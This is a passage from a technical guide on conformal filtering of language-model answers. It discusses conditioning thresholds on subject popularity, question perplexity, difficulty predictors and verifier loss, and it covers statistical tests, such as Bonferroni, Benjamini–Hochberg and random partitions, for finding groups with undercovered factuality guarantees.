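Popularity also changes after the model's training ends. A politician who won an election last month may have millions of page views but hardly appear in the training text. Current views would group that politician with long-famous people, and the group's threshold might be too lenient for the politician. Views from before training ended are probably a better guide to what the model knows, and a page that didn't exist then can count as zero. The ratio of recent to earlier views could be a second variable, marking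 subjects with a lot of new information. An operator that switches to a model with more recent training data should update the date of the counts and recalibrate.

### The subject's popularity and the answer's

In the question "Where was this player born?", the player is the subject and the city is the answer. The operator can condition on the subject's popularity because they can look it up from the prompt, but not on the popularity of the *true* answer, because that requires the reference answer.

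The popularity of the answer that the model *gives* is a permissible conditioning variable, like others computed from the response. The operator can also count the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the given answer. Ni and colleagues tested how much each count improved predictions of correctness made from the token probability. They trained a small network on half of the questions to predict whether an answer was correct, and tested it on the other half. The table shows the share of answers it classified correctly, averaged over models and three sets of questions.

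| Information used | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Token probability alone | 77.1% |
| With the subject's popularity | 77.9% |
| With the given answer's popularity | 78.7% |
| With articles mentioning both | 82.6% |
| With all three counts | 83.7% |

The subject's popularity added less than a point. Counting articles that mention both the subject and the answer helped much more, probably because a wrong answer can be famous without being connected to the subject. It helped least on basketball, where few articles mention both the player and the city. When the models estimated all three counts themselves, the share was 79.0%, so external counts were better, but the models' estimates still helped somewhat.

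These results are about separating right short answers from wrong ones and don't include measurements of coverage. They suggest using the shared-article count to improve the confidence score rather than as a conditioning variable. The count would also vary across the claims in a 30-claim biography, whereas the subject's popularity is a single number for the whole answer and so fits more easily into a group guarantee.

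### Biographies grouped by page views

Cherian and colleagues ran the best-known test of popularity as a conditioning variable. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, now several generations old, for short biographies of 8,516 people. GPT-4o split the biographies into claims, and a model checked each claim against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. A filtered biography met the criterion if it contained at most three false claims.

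They divided the subjects into five bands, with boundaries at 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1 million monthly views. In each of 200 trials, they calibrated on 5,890 biographies and tested on 2,500. Under a single threshold, coverage varied between the bands and was substantially lower for subjects who were probably rare in the training data.

Letting the threshold vary with page views brought coverage close to the target in all five bands. The filter kept more claims about frequently viewed people and fewer about obscure ones. The bands were a reasonably demanding test, because the cubic threshold does not guarantee coverage in each of them. The top band is the least informative, since a sample of names from Wikipedia probably includes very few people with a million views a month. The cap also gave everyone in the top 5% the same threshold.

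In Noh and colleagues' biography test, which allowed no false claims, a single-threshold filter left an 11-point coverage gap between the least and most viewed subjects, but it kept only 2% or 3% of the claims, too few for practical use. The method of Cherian and colleagues narrowed the gap to 2 points, with coverage of 79% and 81% at an 80% target. Noh and colleagues' own method kept 36% of the claims about the least viewed subjects, 46% in the middle band and 51% for the most viewed.

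The judgements may be less reliable for obscure people, because a short Wikipedia page supports few claims and a checker limited to "true" or "false" may mark a true but undocumented claim as false. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) avoids this by allowing a third verdict, "unverifiable". It checked 20,092 claims from an encyclopedia that a language model had written from memory. As the articles moved from their starting point to less documented subjects, the share of claims judged true fell from 94% to 56%. The share judged false stayed below 2%, so nearly all of the drop came from an increase in unverifiable claims.

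Some of the undercoverage for obscure people in the earlier experiments could therefore come from missing evidence. A stricter threshold would then delete true claims that the checker couldn't confirm. That may still suit an operator who promises users that every remaining claim has support in a source. An operator who promises that the claims are true should have people check a sample of the claims marked false in the least-viewed band, using sources other than Wikipedia.

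### Popularity among overlapping demographic groups

Liu and Wu tested popularity alongside other features of the subject. They took 8,541 people from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, and generated biographies of them with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, both also long outdated. From Wikidata they took each person's number of properties, nationality (in four world regions), sex or gender, and whether the person played professional sport or had an entry in IMDb, a film and television database. They grouped people by single features and by pairs of features, which gave 77 overlapping groups, such as women, or North Americans with few properties.

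The experiment compared two kinds of threshold, each with and without the groups. The first was a single threshold for everyone. Its group version repeatedly found the group with the worst coverage error, weighted by group size, and gave that group its own threshold. Because groups overlap, a later correction can partly undo an earlier one. The second kind used quantile regression to make the threshold depend on the confidences of the claims in the biography, and its group version added terms for the individual features.

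With quantile regression and a 90% target, the coverage error for people with fewer than 25 properties was 5.6 percentage points for Llama and 6.6 for Mistral. Adding the group terms reduced these errors to 1.7 and 1.2 points. For both models, the five groups that improved most consisted of people with few properties.

The error rose slightly for several other groups. For Llama, it rose from 1.5 to 2.3 points for men from Asia and the Pacific. For Mistral, it rose from 2.8 to 3.5 points for women from Europe and the Middle East, and from 1.6 to 2.8 for North American athletes. Differences of this size could easily be chance, because the smallest groups had about 85 people in each test set, and random variation alone produces an average error of about 2.6 points in a group that small. The quantile regression also had no terms for pairs of features, so the method does not ensure coverage for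 groups defined by two features, such as North American athletes.

The ranking of groups changed when improvement was measured from a single threshold. For Llama, the group that improved most was people with at least 100 properties and an IMDb entry, whose error fell from 3.2 to 1.4 points. For Mistral, it was people from Europe and the Middle East with at least 100 properties. Liu and Wu report detailed results only for the groups that changed most in either direction, but people with few properties and an IMDb entry appear in all four comparisons. The table shows their coverage error in percentage points.

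| Starting threshold | Llama, without groups | Llama, with groups | Mistral, without groups | Mistral, with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everybody | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Depends on confidences | 5.6 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 1.7 |

Most of this group's error appeared only when the threshold depended on the confidences, probably because the same confidences correspond to a different accuracy for little-documented people, so a rule fitted mainly to better-documented people gives them the wrong threshold. Liu and Wu's calibration results support this explanation. After a correction that ignored groups, Llama's confidences were typically about 28 points away from its accuracy for people from Europe and the Middle East with few properties. Correcting by group reduced the gap to about 12 points. A team whose threshold varies with the confidences therefore has more reason to test popularity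 than a team with a single threshold.

Coverage error is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether coverage was too low or too high. An error of 5.6 points at a 90% target could mean coverage of 84.4%, with too many false claims getting through, or 95.6%, with the filter deleting more than it needs to. Cherian and colleagues' biography experiment suggests that low coverage is more likely for obscure people. But that experiment's threshold did not depend on the confidences, and Liu and Wu's comparison shows how much that can matter. A report on coverage should therefore state whether each error is above or below the target.

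The demographic features gave less reason to use separate thresholds. With Mistral, the error for women rose from 1.4 points with a single threshold to 1.9 points after the group corrections.

Liu and Wu also ran the experiment on a smaller set of 683 people, using 546 for calibration. On this set, the group methods barely changed coverage error. With so few biographies spread over many groups, any real differences between the groups' required thresholds are hard to estimate.

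### Evidence from newer models

More recent models still make more mistakes about obscure subjects. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) measured the share of claims in long answers that sources supported. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. It was less sensitive to popularity than the smaller Llama and Qwen models. An entity's location had no clear effect, which is consistent with the small differences between nationalities in Liu and Wu's experiment. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, models invented fewer authors for papers with more citations in every discipline tested.

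Rarity also lowers accuracy when the reasoning is equally hard. *CommonWhy* (2026) builds questions about well-known and little-known entities from the same commonsense rules, so that only popularity differs. Every model did worse on the little-known entities. So did systems that answer from a database of facts, which suggests that access to stored facts doesn't remove the effect.

This pattern does not hold for every model. *Beyond Questions* measured the precision of the facts models gave about 200 entities in each of three popularity bands. For DeepSeek V3.2, precision rose from 37% in the lowest band to 43% and 48% in the next two. For Llama 4 Scout, it was 46%, 43% and 43% from the lowest band to the highest, so the rarest entities did no worse. Llama 4 Scout produced only about 9% of the expected facts in every band. It may be leaving out facts it would get wrong, in which case conditioning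 on popularity might correct little.

These papers all measure errors before any filtering. They give good reason to test popularity on a current model, but they can't show whether that model's confidence score already catches the additional errors.

Retrieval makes the case for conditioning on popularity less certain. In *RiDiC*, adding Wikipedia search results and linked pages as evidence raised the measured precision of Llama and Qwen on rare entities in English. Extra evidence can raise precision by improving the answers or by letting a checker confirm claims it would otherwise reject. Feng and colleagues included PopQA in their test of conformal filtering with retrieval, but they grouped the questions by dataset, not by the subject's popularity.

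If a system answers from retrieved documents, the number of relevant passages it finds may be a better variable than the entity's popularity. A company's assistant might have a full manual for a product that has never had a Wikipedia page, but only one outdated press release about the company's famous founder. Counting passages doesn't require entity linking, but the operator would have to recalibrate after large changes to the document collection, because they change the counts.

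## Question perplexity and predicted difficulty

Perplexity and predicted difficulty work for any prompt, whereas popularity counts require a named entity to look up, which many prompts lack. Perplexity is computed directly from the probabilities a language model gives to the words of the question, while a difficulty predictor has to be trained on judged answers.

### How perplexity behaves

A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Perplexity* measures how well it predicted the tokens that actually came:

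perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)),

where T is the number of tokens. For four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the average logarithm is −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.83. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. The lowest possible value is 1.

Rare names raise perplexity, especially in short questions. If every token has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4 at any length. Replacing one token with a piece of an unusual surname that has a probability of 0.001 raises the perplexity to about 7 in a ten-token question but only to 4.6 in a forty-token one. Longer questions also give the model more context, which makes their later tokens easier to predict.

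The language of a question has a less predictable effect on perplexity. A model trained on little Welsh will give Welsh words low probability, but if the tokeniser splits those words into many pieces, the last pieces of each word may be easy to predict and lower the perplexity. Spelling mistakes and dialect also raise perplexity, even when the question is easy. A team can check which tokens are responsible by listing the least probable ones in its high-perplexity prompts. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) applies a similar check to pairs of sentences, calculating how much of the difference in perplexity comes from the words that matter to the contrast.

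Calibrating on public benchmarks can also make the threshold for low-perplexity questions too lenient. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, warns that perplexity can come close to 1 on text the model saw in training, so the lowest perplexity band may consist largely of benchmark questions the model has memorised. A threshold calibrated on those questions may not suit users' questions, which will have low perplexity only because their wording is common.

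The calculation should also leave out the operator's instructions, because 500 tokens of fixed instructions would outweigh a twelve-token question. The instructions can still serve as context for predicting the user's tokens.

Many hosted models don't return probabilities for prompt tokens, so the operator can compute perplexity with a small open model instead. This perplexity is a permissible conditioning variable if the same small model scores both the calibration prompts and the new ones. However, it measures how unusual the question is for the small model, which may know much less than the model that answers.

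### Perplexity and wrong answers

The idea that familiar wording helps goes back at least to *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022), which proposed that models perform better on prompts with lower perplexity. It compared different wordings of the same task, averaging perplexity over 1,000 inputs. This helps in choosing an instruction, but it doesn't identify the questions a model will fail on.

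*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether a model's perplexity on a question predicts whether its most likely answer is correct. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model gets right ranks above a randomly chosen one it gets wrong, so 50% is chance. For Phi-3 mini (3.8 billion parameters), perplexity scored 61.8% on TriviaQA, 57.7% on science questions and 53.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether it could answer scored 64.9%, 61.3% and 53.3%. Both signals are weak, and on GSM8K they are close to chance.

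Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, got a worse result for perplexity. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one of five sampled answers was correct, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They then used each signal to sort questions into solvable and unsolvable, with a cut-off chosen on 500 separate questions. The table shows macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the two results; a perfect score is 1.

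| Signal | Qwen3 4B, maths | Qwen3 4B, science | OLMo2 7B, maths | OLMo2 7B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question perplexity | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Same sum, not divided by length | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Probability of "yes, I can answer" | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Least likely token in one answer | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
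| Random sorting | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Sorting questions by perplexity, on the assumption that lower perplexity means an easier question, did worse than random sorting in three of the four settings. For mathematics, the opposite may be true. The questions ranged from GSM8K to competition problems, and a competition problem in standard notation could well be more predictable than a GSM8K word problem. Setting a conformal threshold from the scores in each perplexity band wouldn't require the assumption, so these results don't rule out perplexity as a conditioning variable. They do show that its relation to errors can't be assumed to carry over from one kind of question to another.

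The second row of the table is more encouraging. Sorting by the total surprisal of the tokens, without dividing by their number, beat random sorting every time. But this total grows with the length of the question, so length may explain much of the improvement, and length is simpler to compute.

No published conformal study appears to set thresholds for filtered answers or answer sets by question perplexity. The closest is *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025), which builds sets of possible next tokens and reports coverage by the probability the model gave to the true token. Coverage was 91.3% where that probability was above 0.5 and 88.1% where it was 0.1 or less. But the true token is the label in that task, so its probability can't be used to choose a threshold. The work on question perplexity measures errors before any filtering, so a team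 that wants to use perplexity will have to measure the coverage gap itself.

### Training a difficulty predictor

A predictor trained on judged answers can learn which features of a question matter for a particular model. The team trains the predictor on the discovery set, freezes it, and uses the same set to choose cut-offs that divide the predictor's output into bands. Each band is then an ordinary group with its own threshold.

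In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of predictor on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The first, an assessor, sees only an embedding of the question from a separate encoder and learns to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The second, a probe, uses the model's internal activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. To build the probe, they took the difference between the average activations for questions the model got right and for those it got wrong. This difference defines a direction, and a new question's score is how far its activations lie along it.

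The assessor was slightly better on TriviaQA, where both had trained, but the probe was clearly better on other factual questions. The probe's AUROC was 10 to 22 points higher than the best alternative's on the birth years of notable people, and 5 to 18 points higher on which country a city is in. Neither kind could predict success on GSM8K after training on trivia. An operator who can only reach the model through an API has to use an assessor, and should train it on questions like those it will be used on.

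The probe performed well with only 160 judged questions and matched its full-data performance with 2,560. However, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which the models were neither very good nor very bad, so wrong answers were plentiful. If half of the 160 answers were wrong, the probe had 80 errors to learn from. A team may prefer to predict the failures that remain after filtering, since those lower coverage. With 90% coverage, collecting 80 such failures takes about 800 judged prompts.

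Another option is to predict the conformity score itself, as Rubashevskii and colleagues did with their small network. Every judged prompt then provides some information about the threshold, including prompts the filter already handles.

The guarantee holds even when the predictor is bad, but hard prompts can stay undercovered. Suppose a fifth of all prompts are hard, and a single threshold covers 70% of those and 95% of the rest, which makes 90% overall. If the predictor flags a fifth of prompts at random, the flagged and unflagged groups each contain one-fifth hard prompts. The single threshold already covers 90% of each group, so separate thresholds change almost nothing, and coverage of the hard prompts stays at 70%. Each threshold is also set from fewer calibration prompts.

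Separate thresholds based on a mediocre predictor help some hard prompts and hurt others. If 60% of the prompts the predictor flags are hard, coverage under the single threshold is 80% in the flagged group and 92.5% in the other. Separate thresholds bring both groups to 90%, which helps the 12 hard prompts in every 100 that the predictor catches. But the 8 it misses get a more lenient filter than under the single threshold, and their coverage drops below 70%. The operator can prevent this by never letting a group's threshold fall below the single one, but the filter then keeps fewer true claims on the easy prompts.

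A difficulty predictor can also test well by recognising the source of a question. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to forecast whether they could solve a problem. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, these forecasts had a macro-F1 of 0.80. When the researchers shuffled the forecasts among questions from the same benchmark, so that only the difference between benchmarks remained, the score fell by only 3 to 10 points across six models. Most of the advantage over random sorting therefore came from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. If a service already groups its prompts by topic or channel, such a predictor may add little within each group.

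Predictors are also specific to the model whose success they are trained to forecast. Yang and colleagues tested one model's predictor on programming problems. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with that model's success rate after controlling for a second model's success, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with the second model's success after controlling for the first's. An operator who replaces the language model should therefore retrain the predictor as well as recalibrate.

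Training a model to assess itself changes the weights that produce the answers, which is another reason to recalibrate. A separate probe doesn't change those weights, but it was less accurate in the same experiments, scoring about 0.70 on mathematics and 0.55 on science, compared with 0.84 and 0.66 for the model trained to assess itself.

### Agreement among answers and verifier loss

Signals computed from the answers were much stronger in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Agreement among five sampled answers was the best method that needed no training. For the science questions, part of this result is automatic, because a question with at least three correct answers out of five necessarily has some agreement.

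*Answer entropy* turns agreement into a number. The operator samples several answers, groups those that amount to the same answer, and computes

H = −Σ fⱼ log fⱼ,

where fⱼ is the share of samples in group j. Five identical answers give an entropy of 0, a split of four to one gives 0.50, and five different answers give 1.61. How the code treats broken output can matter. In Yang and colleagues' version, all answers that the software couldn't parse formed one group, so five garbled answers would count as perfect agreement.

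Entropy can't detect when a model repeats the same outdated fact in every sample. It also adds little information when the confidence score already depends on repetition across samples. Conditioning on it can still be worthwhile then, because the confidence score may mean different things on prompts with high and low agreement, as it did for well-documented and little-documented people in the biographies Liu and Wu studied.

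Verifier loss is the grade that a second model, the verifier, gives each candidate answer. It can detect an error that the first model repeats across candidates, if the verifier doesn't make the same error. The operator can use either the average or the largest loss among a prompt's candidates.

### Length and confidence on medical questions

Cherian and colleagues' medical experiment is the main example of response-based variables in claim filtering. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the questions, GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each claim against a reference answer. The threshold was a linear function, with an intercept, of the prompt and response lengths in characters and the mean and standard deviation of the claims' frequency scores (Mohri and Hashimoto's repetition-based confidence).

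The spread of the scores might matter as well as the mean. An answer whose four claims score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has the same mean as one whose four claims all score 0.7. A filter can remove the one doubtful claim from the first answer, but any threshold applied to the second keeps all four claims or deletes all four.

Cherian and colleagues also used the same features to decide how much coverage to promise. For "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", a filter at the 90% level deleted almost the whole answer. They promised 63% for that question instead, and the filter kept nearly all of the answer. To choose these levels, they split their discovery data in half, tried 50 error rates on one half, and recorded the strictest level at which each answer in the other half kept at least 70% of its claims. They then fitted a rule that predicts the level from the four features. The promised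 levels for new questions ranged from 50% to 85%.

The promised coverage levels were accurate on average. Over 100 random splits, each with 2,354 calibration questions and 500 test questions, answers promised 60% to 65% coverage met the criterion about 60% to 65% of the time, and answers in the other bands also met it at about their promised rates. The theory guaranteed this result because Cherian and colleagues had included an indicator for each band in the function class, so the result is a successful check on the implementation.

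The experiment provides much less evidence about the four features as conditioning variables. The main results don't show coverage separately for short and long responses, or for answers with high and low average confidence, and there is no comparison with a threshold that ignores the features. Retention at the 90% level rose from 24% to 39%, but this was because of a better confidence score that combined four existing ones. The features are easy to compute, so anyone choosing variables for a medical service can test them, but the experiment doesn't establish that any of them reveals a real coverage gap.

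A simulation by Cherian and colleagues gives a firmer reason to include such features when tuning a confidence score. They generated numerical data whose noise increased with one feature, and tuned the score to make the prediction intervals as short as possible. When the tuning enforced only average coverage, the intervals were shorter but coverage was very poor where the noise was high. When it enforced coverage conditional on the features, coverage stayed close to the target throughout. Tuning a score to retain more claims could cause the same uneven coverage in claim filtering, so a team should choose its conditioning variables before it starts tuning.

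### Verifier loss on school mathematics

Ye and colleagues ran the most detailed test of difficulty as a conditioning variable, using a method called Conditional Factuality Control. On GSM8K, with answers from Llama 3 8B, they made the threshold a quadratic function of difficulty, which they measured as the average verifier loss of five answers. The table gives the results for a 95% target, with the questions divided into five equal bins by difficulty.

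| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage in the worst bin | Answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of top candidates for every question | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| One threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Threshold by difficulty, no conformal correction | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.01 |
| Conditional Factuality Control, basic | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| Conditional Factuality Control, conservative | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |

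The basic variant shortens the answer set by going through the accepted answers in the order the model produced them and stopping after the one with the best grade. The conservative variant keeps every accepted answer and aims for slightly more than the target coverage, to allow for random variation in the calibration sample. Without the shortening or the extra margin, the method returned 4.08 answers. Nearly three quarters of the drop from 4.73 to 2.35 therefore comes from the shortening, and the rest comes from conditioning on difficulty.

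Replacing the single threshold with one based on difficulty raised coverage in the worst bin by almost 9 points. But returning just the top candidate for every question, with no conditioning, gave 86.5% coverage in the worst bin (first row of the table), only 2 points less than the difficulty-based threshold. With a 90% target, the basic variant reached 86.4%, so the advantage over returning one candidate disappeared.

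The likely explanation is that the single threshold was returning empty sets. If it accepted all five answers on 95% of the questions and none on the other 5%, it would return 4.75 on average, close to the reported 4.73. An empty set fails the criterion, unlike an empty answer in claim filtering. Hard questions are defined as those whose answers have high losses, so they are the first to have every answer rejected by a fixed limit on the loss. Some of the gap between the bins therefore follows from using the same losses to define difficulty and to accept answers. A rule that always returns the best-graded candidate would close much of the gap without any conditioning variable.

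The worst bin also remained 6.5 points short of the target. Chance explains part of this gap. With 130 test questions per bin, for example, the lowest of five bins would typically come out about 2 points below 95% even if true coverage were 95% in every bin. The quadratic function may also fit the hardest questions badly.

A third possibility is that none of the five samples was correct. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls a prompt matchable if the correct answer appears among the samples. If 11% of the hardest questions are not matchable, coverage on that group is at most 89%. The paper offers a weaker guarantee, computed only from matchable calibration prompts, that the set will include the correct answer with, say, 90% probability if the samples contain it. In a bin where 89% of prompts are matchable, overall coverage could then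 be only 80%. Users also can't tell whether a prompt is matchable, because that depends on the label.

More samples should help if missing answers are the problem. When Ye and colleagues increased the number of samples to 20 per question at a 90% target, coverage in the worst bin rose only from 86.4% to 87.7%, while the average set size grew from 1.5 to 3.8 answers.

In their simulation, where each prompt's true difficulty is known, conditioning on difficulty raised coverage in the worst of ten bins from 57.4% to 88.7%, against a target of 90%. Returning a fixed number of candidates barely changed coverage in that bin (58.2%). Difficulty can therefore be an excellent conditioning variable when the operator knows it exactly and has 10,000 calibration prompts, as in the simulation. The GSM8K result is a better guide to what a proxy for difficulty achieves.

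### Three feature maps on TriviaQA

For TriviaQA, Ye and colleagues compared three versions of the threshold, which they call feature maps. The first was linear in answer entropy, and the second was linear in the largest verifier loss among the candidates. The third split prompts into two groups. They ranked each prompt by entropy and by largest loss, took the higher of its two ranks, and labelled the top 7.5% as hard. The table shows coverage for a target of 70%.

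| Feature map | Basic, overall | Basic, worst group | Conservative, overall | Conservative, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in entropy | 66.9% | 45.1% | 70.6% | 53.2% |
| Linear in largest loss | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.7% | 57.4% |
| Two groups | 68.4% | 62.8% | 70.0% | 69.2% |

This is weaker evidence for the two-group map than it appears, because all three maps were evidently judged on that map's own groups. Ye and colleagues report the same baseline figures for all three maps, with worst-group coverage of 49.3% for a single threshold and 55.9% for a single top candidate. Neither baseline uses a feature map, so its answers wouldn't change from one map to another, but its worst-group coverage would almost certainly change if each map came with its own groups. The figures also match those in the main TriviaQA results, which use the two groups of the third map.

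The third map was therefore bound to do well. Its function class contains an indicator for the hard group, so in theory it has guaranteed 70% coverage in the group that the test measures, while the linear maps have no such guarantee. If the test had used five bands of entropy, the entropy map might have come first. A fairer comparison would score every map on all three maps' groups, using prompts that were not used to choose the maps. Ye and colleagues describe the third map as the best they found, and don't mention a separate set of prompts for the search. The third map's cut-off also comes from the calibration data, but this is a much smaller problem.

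The basic variant's coverage fell short, at 62.8%, mostly because the sets were shortened. Stopping at the best-graded answer can discard a correct answer that came later, which the coverage theorem doesn't account for. Without the shortening, the two-group map reached 68.9% coverage in the hard group, almost as much as the conservative variant. A team that needs the guarantee should return the full set.

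The comparison does show that a linear function of entropy protects prompts at the extremes poorly. With that function, even the conservative variant covered only 53.2% of the hard group, less than the coverage from returning one top candidate for every prompt. The two-group threshold corrected a large shortfall in the hard group, raising coverage from 49.3% to 69.2%, while the average number of answers rose only from 0.90 to 0.99. Because the hard group is so small, this gives a correct answer on only about an additional 1.5% of all prompts, if results for the rest stay the same.

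Conditioning on difficulty can also make answer sets larger. At an 80% target on TriviaQA, the conservative variant returned 1.72 answers on average, against 1.43 with a single threshold. In the simulation, the basic variant returned fewer answers than a single threshold at a 90% target (15.5 against 16.7) but more at 80% (10.4 against 9.3). Ye and colleagues prove that the ideal difficulty-based threshold returns no more answers than a single one, but the proof assumes that, at any given level of coverage, increasing coverage slightly takes fewer extra answers on hard prompts than on easy ones. This seems implausible for prompts that the model rarely answers correctly.

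## Testing whether a grouping finds real coverage failures

A team can take candidate conditioning variables from published experiments, but it has to test them on its own judged prompts. To do this, the team sets one threshold for all prompts and measures each group's coverage on prompts not used to form the groups. It then computes an interval for each coverage figure, corrects for the number of groups, and repeats the test on fresh data.

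### The held-out test

The team splits the discovery set into a search half and a test half, leaving the calibration set untouched. It uses the search half to fix the groups, including any clusters or cut-offs, and to set a single trial threshold. It then applies that threshold to the test half and records which outputs meet the criterion. Because neither the groups nor the threshold depends on the test half, measured coverage in each group is an unbiased estimate of the group's true coverage under that threshold.

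The team should compare each group's coverage with that of the other test prompts as well as with the 90% target. If the trial threshold is set using 500 prompts, its true coverage will vary around 90% with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If true coverage is 88%, most groups will look undercovered, even though a slightly stricter threshold for all prompts would fix them.

The intervals are often wider than people expect. If 41 of the 50 outputs in a group meet the criterion, measured coverage is 82%, but the 95% interval runs from 69% to 90% using Wilson's formula, which suits rates near 100%. If 164 of 200 meet it, measured coverage is the same and the interval is 76% to 87%. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) recommends hundreds of samples per group for precision of about a percentage point. At 90% coverage, a standard error of one percentage point requires 900 samples.

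With enough data, even a trivial coverage shortfall becomes statistically significant, so a team can decide beforehand on the smallest shortfall that matters, say 3 percentage points, and test whether a group's shortfall exceeds it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) includes a similar tolerance in its tests.

### The lowest of many groups

The lowest measured coverage is a poor guide because it tends to fall below the target even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a team sorts 1,000 prompts into twenty meaningless groups of 50, and true coverage is 90% in each. Measured coverage in a group is then roughly normal with mean 0.90 and standard deviation

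√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.042.

The smallest of twenty independent standard normal values averages −1.87, so the expected lowest coverage is

0.90 − 1.87 × 0.042 = 0.82.

The exact binomial calculation gives 81.5%. There is a 70% chance that at least one of the twenty groups has measured coverage of 82% or less. The table uses the same approximation to show how the expected lowest coverage depends on the number and size of the groups.

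| Prompts per group | 5 groups | 20 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85% | 82% | 79% |
| 200 | 88% | 86% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 88% | 88% |

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of groups. To keep the chance of any false alarm among twenty groups below 5%, the team flags a group only if its p-value is below 0.25%. The p-value is the probability of a shortfall at least as large as the measured one if the group's true coverage were on target. In a group of 50, a p-value below 0.25% requires at least 13 failures, or measured coverage of 74% or less.

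The correction makes real problems easier to miss. A group with true coverage of 80% would have 13 or more failures out of 50 only about 19% of the time. With 200 prompts in each of the twenty groups, the corrected test would flag such a group nearly 90% of the time. Testing a few large groups is therefore usually better than testing many small ones.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged groups that have no real problem. The team sorts the p-values of its m groups from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most k × q/m, where q is the permitted rate. It then flags the k groups with the smallest values. With twenty groups and q = 10%, the limits are 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and so on. If the three smallest p-values are 0.2%, 0.7% and 1.2% and the rest are above 10%, the procedure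 flags three groups, while Bonferroni's correction at 10% flags one. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that the procedure limits the false discovery rate in large samples for overlapping groups when the outcome is binary, as coverage is.

### Random partitions as a benchmark

A random partition shows how uneven coverage would look if the grouping were unrelated to coverage. The team keeps the list of covered and uncovered test prompts, shuffles the group labels, and measures coverage in each group again. It repeats this a thousand times and counts the shuffles in which the lowest group coverage is at least as low as in the real grouping. If there are 8 such shuffles, the p-value is (8 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.9%.

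The random groups must be the same sizes as the real ones because coverage varies more in small groups. If groups overlap, the team shuffles the coverage results among the prompts and keeps the group memberships fixed. Both methods account for the number of groups, so no further correction is needed. The team can also compare the average distance from overall coverage, weighted by group size, which is more sensitive than the minimum coverage when many groups differ slightly from the overall figure.

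For three random groups of about 670 answers at 80% coverage, the benchmark is an average gap of 2.6 points between the highest and lowest coverage. Noh and colleagues report a smaller gap of 2 points between medical intents, but much larger gaps of 11 points by page views and by text-based risk on medical questions.

Average errors should also be compared with what chance would produce. Liu and Wu found that the coverage error averaged over their 77 groups reached about 10 points in some settings, even though overall coverage had almost no error. Random variation is largest at a 50% target, and even there chance alone would produce an average error of only about 4.3 points in their smallest groups. The 10-point error therefore probably reflects real differences in coverage between groups.

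Shuffling treats the prompts as independent. If the test half contains fifty rewordings of one question, their answers will tend to succeed or fail together, and an embedding cluster that contains them will look much worse or better than a random group. The team should remove near-duplicates or shuffle all rewordings of a question as a unit.

### Fresh data

Prompts that arrived later or through another channel give stronger evidence than new random splits of the same prompts, provided they are judged after the team has written down which groups it expects to be undercovered. New splits don't count as repeating the test because they reuse the same answers and judgements.

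A grouping can pass a test on held-out data from one source and still leave large shortfalls on another. Noh and colleagues tested a deliberately severe shift, calibrating on medical questions that the model tended to answer factually and testing on questions where it was more prone to invent things. Even with separate thresholds for low, medium and high textual risk, coverage was only 68%, 65% and 77% against a target of 80%. Resampling the calibration questions to resemble the test questions changed these figures to 76%, 84% and 75%.

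### Searching for undercovered regions

A team can also search for groups that nobody has proposed, using any permissible variables, such as response length, page views and the numbers in an embedding.

*Worst-slab coverage* is the oldest of the common search methods. A slab is a band of the feature space. The method picks a direction, measures how far each prompt lies along it, and takes all prompts between two limits. *Knowing what you know* (2020) proposes drawing 1,000 random directions and reporting the lowest coverage in any slab that holds at least a chosen share of the prompts. The method can find a problem with medium-length prompts, or with some weighted combination of length and popularity. It can miss a small pocket of failures in an embedding space, because every wide slab through the pocket also includes many prompts without problems. It also works poorly for categories such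 as topic.

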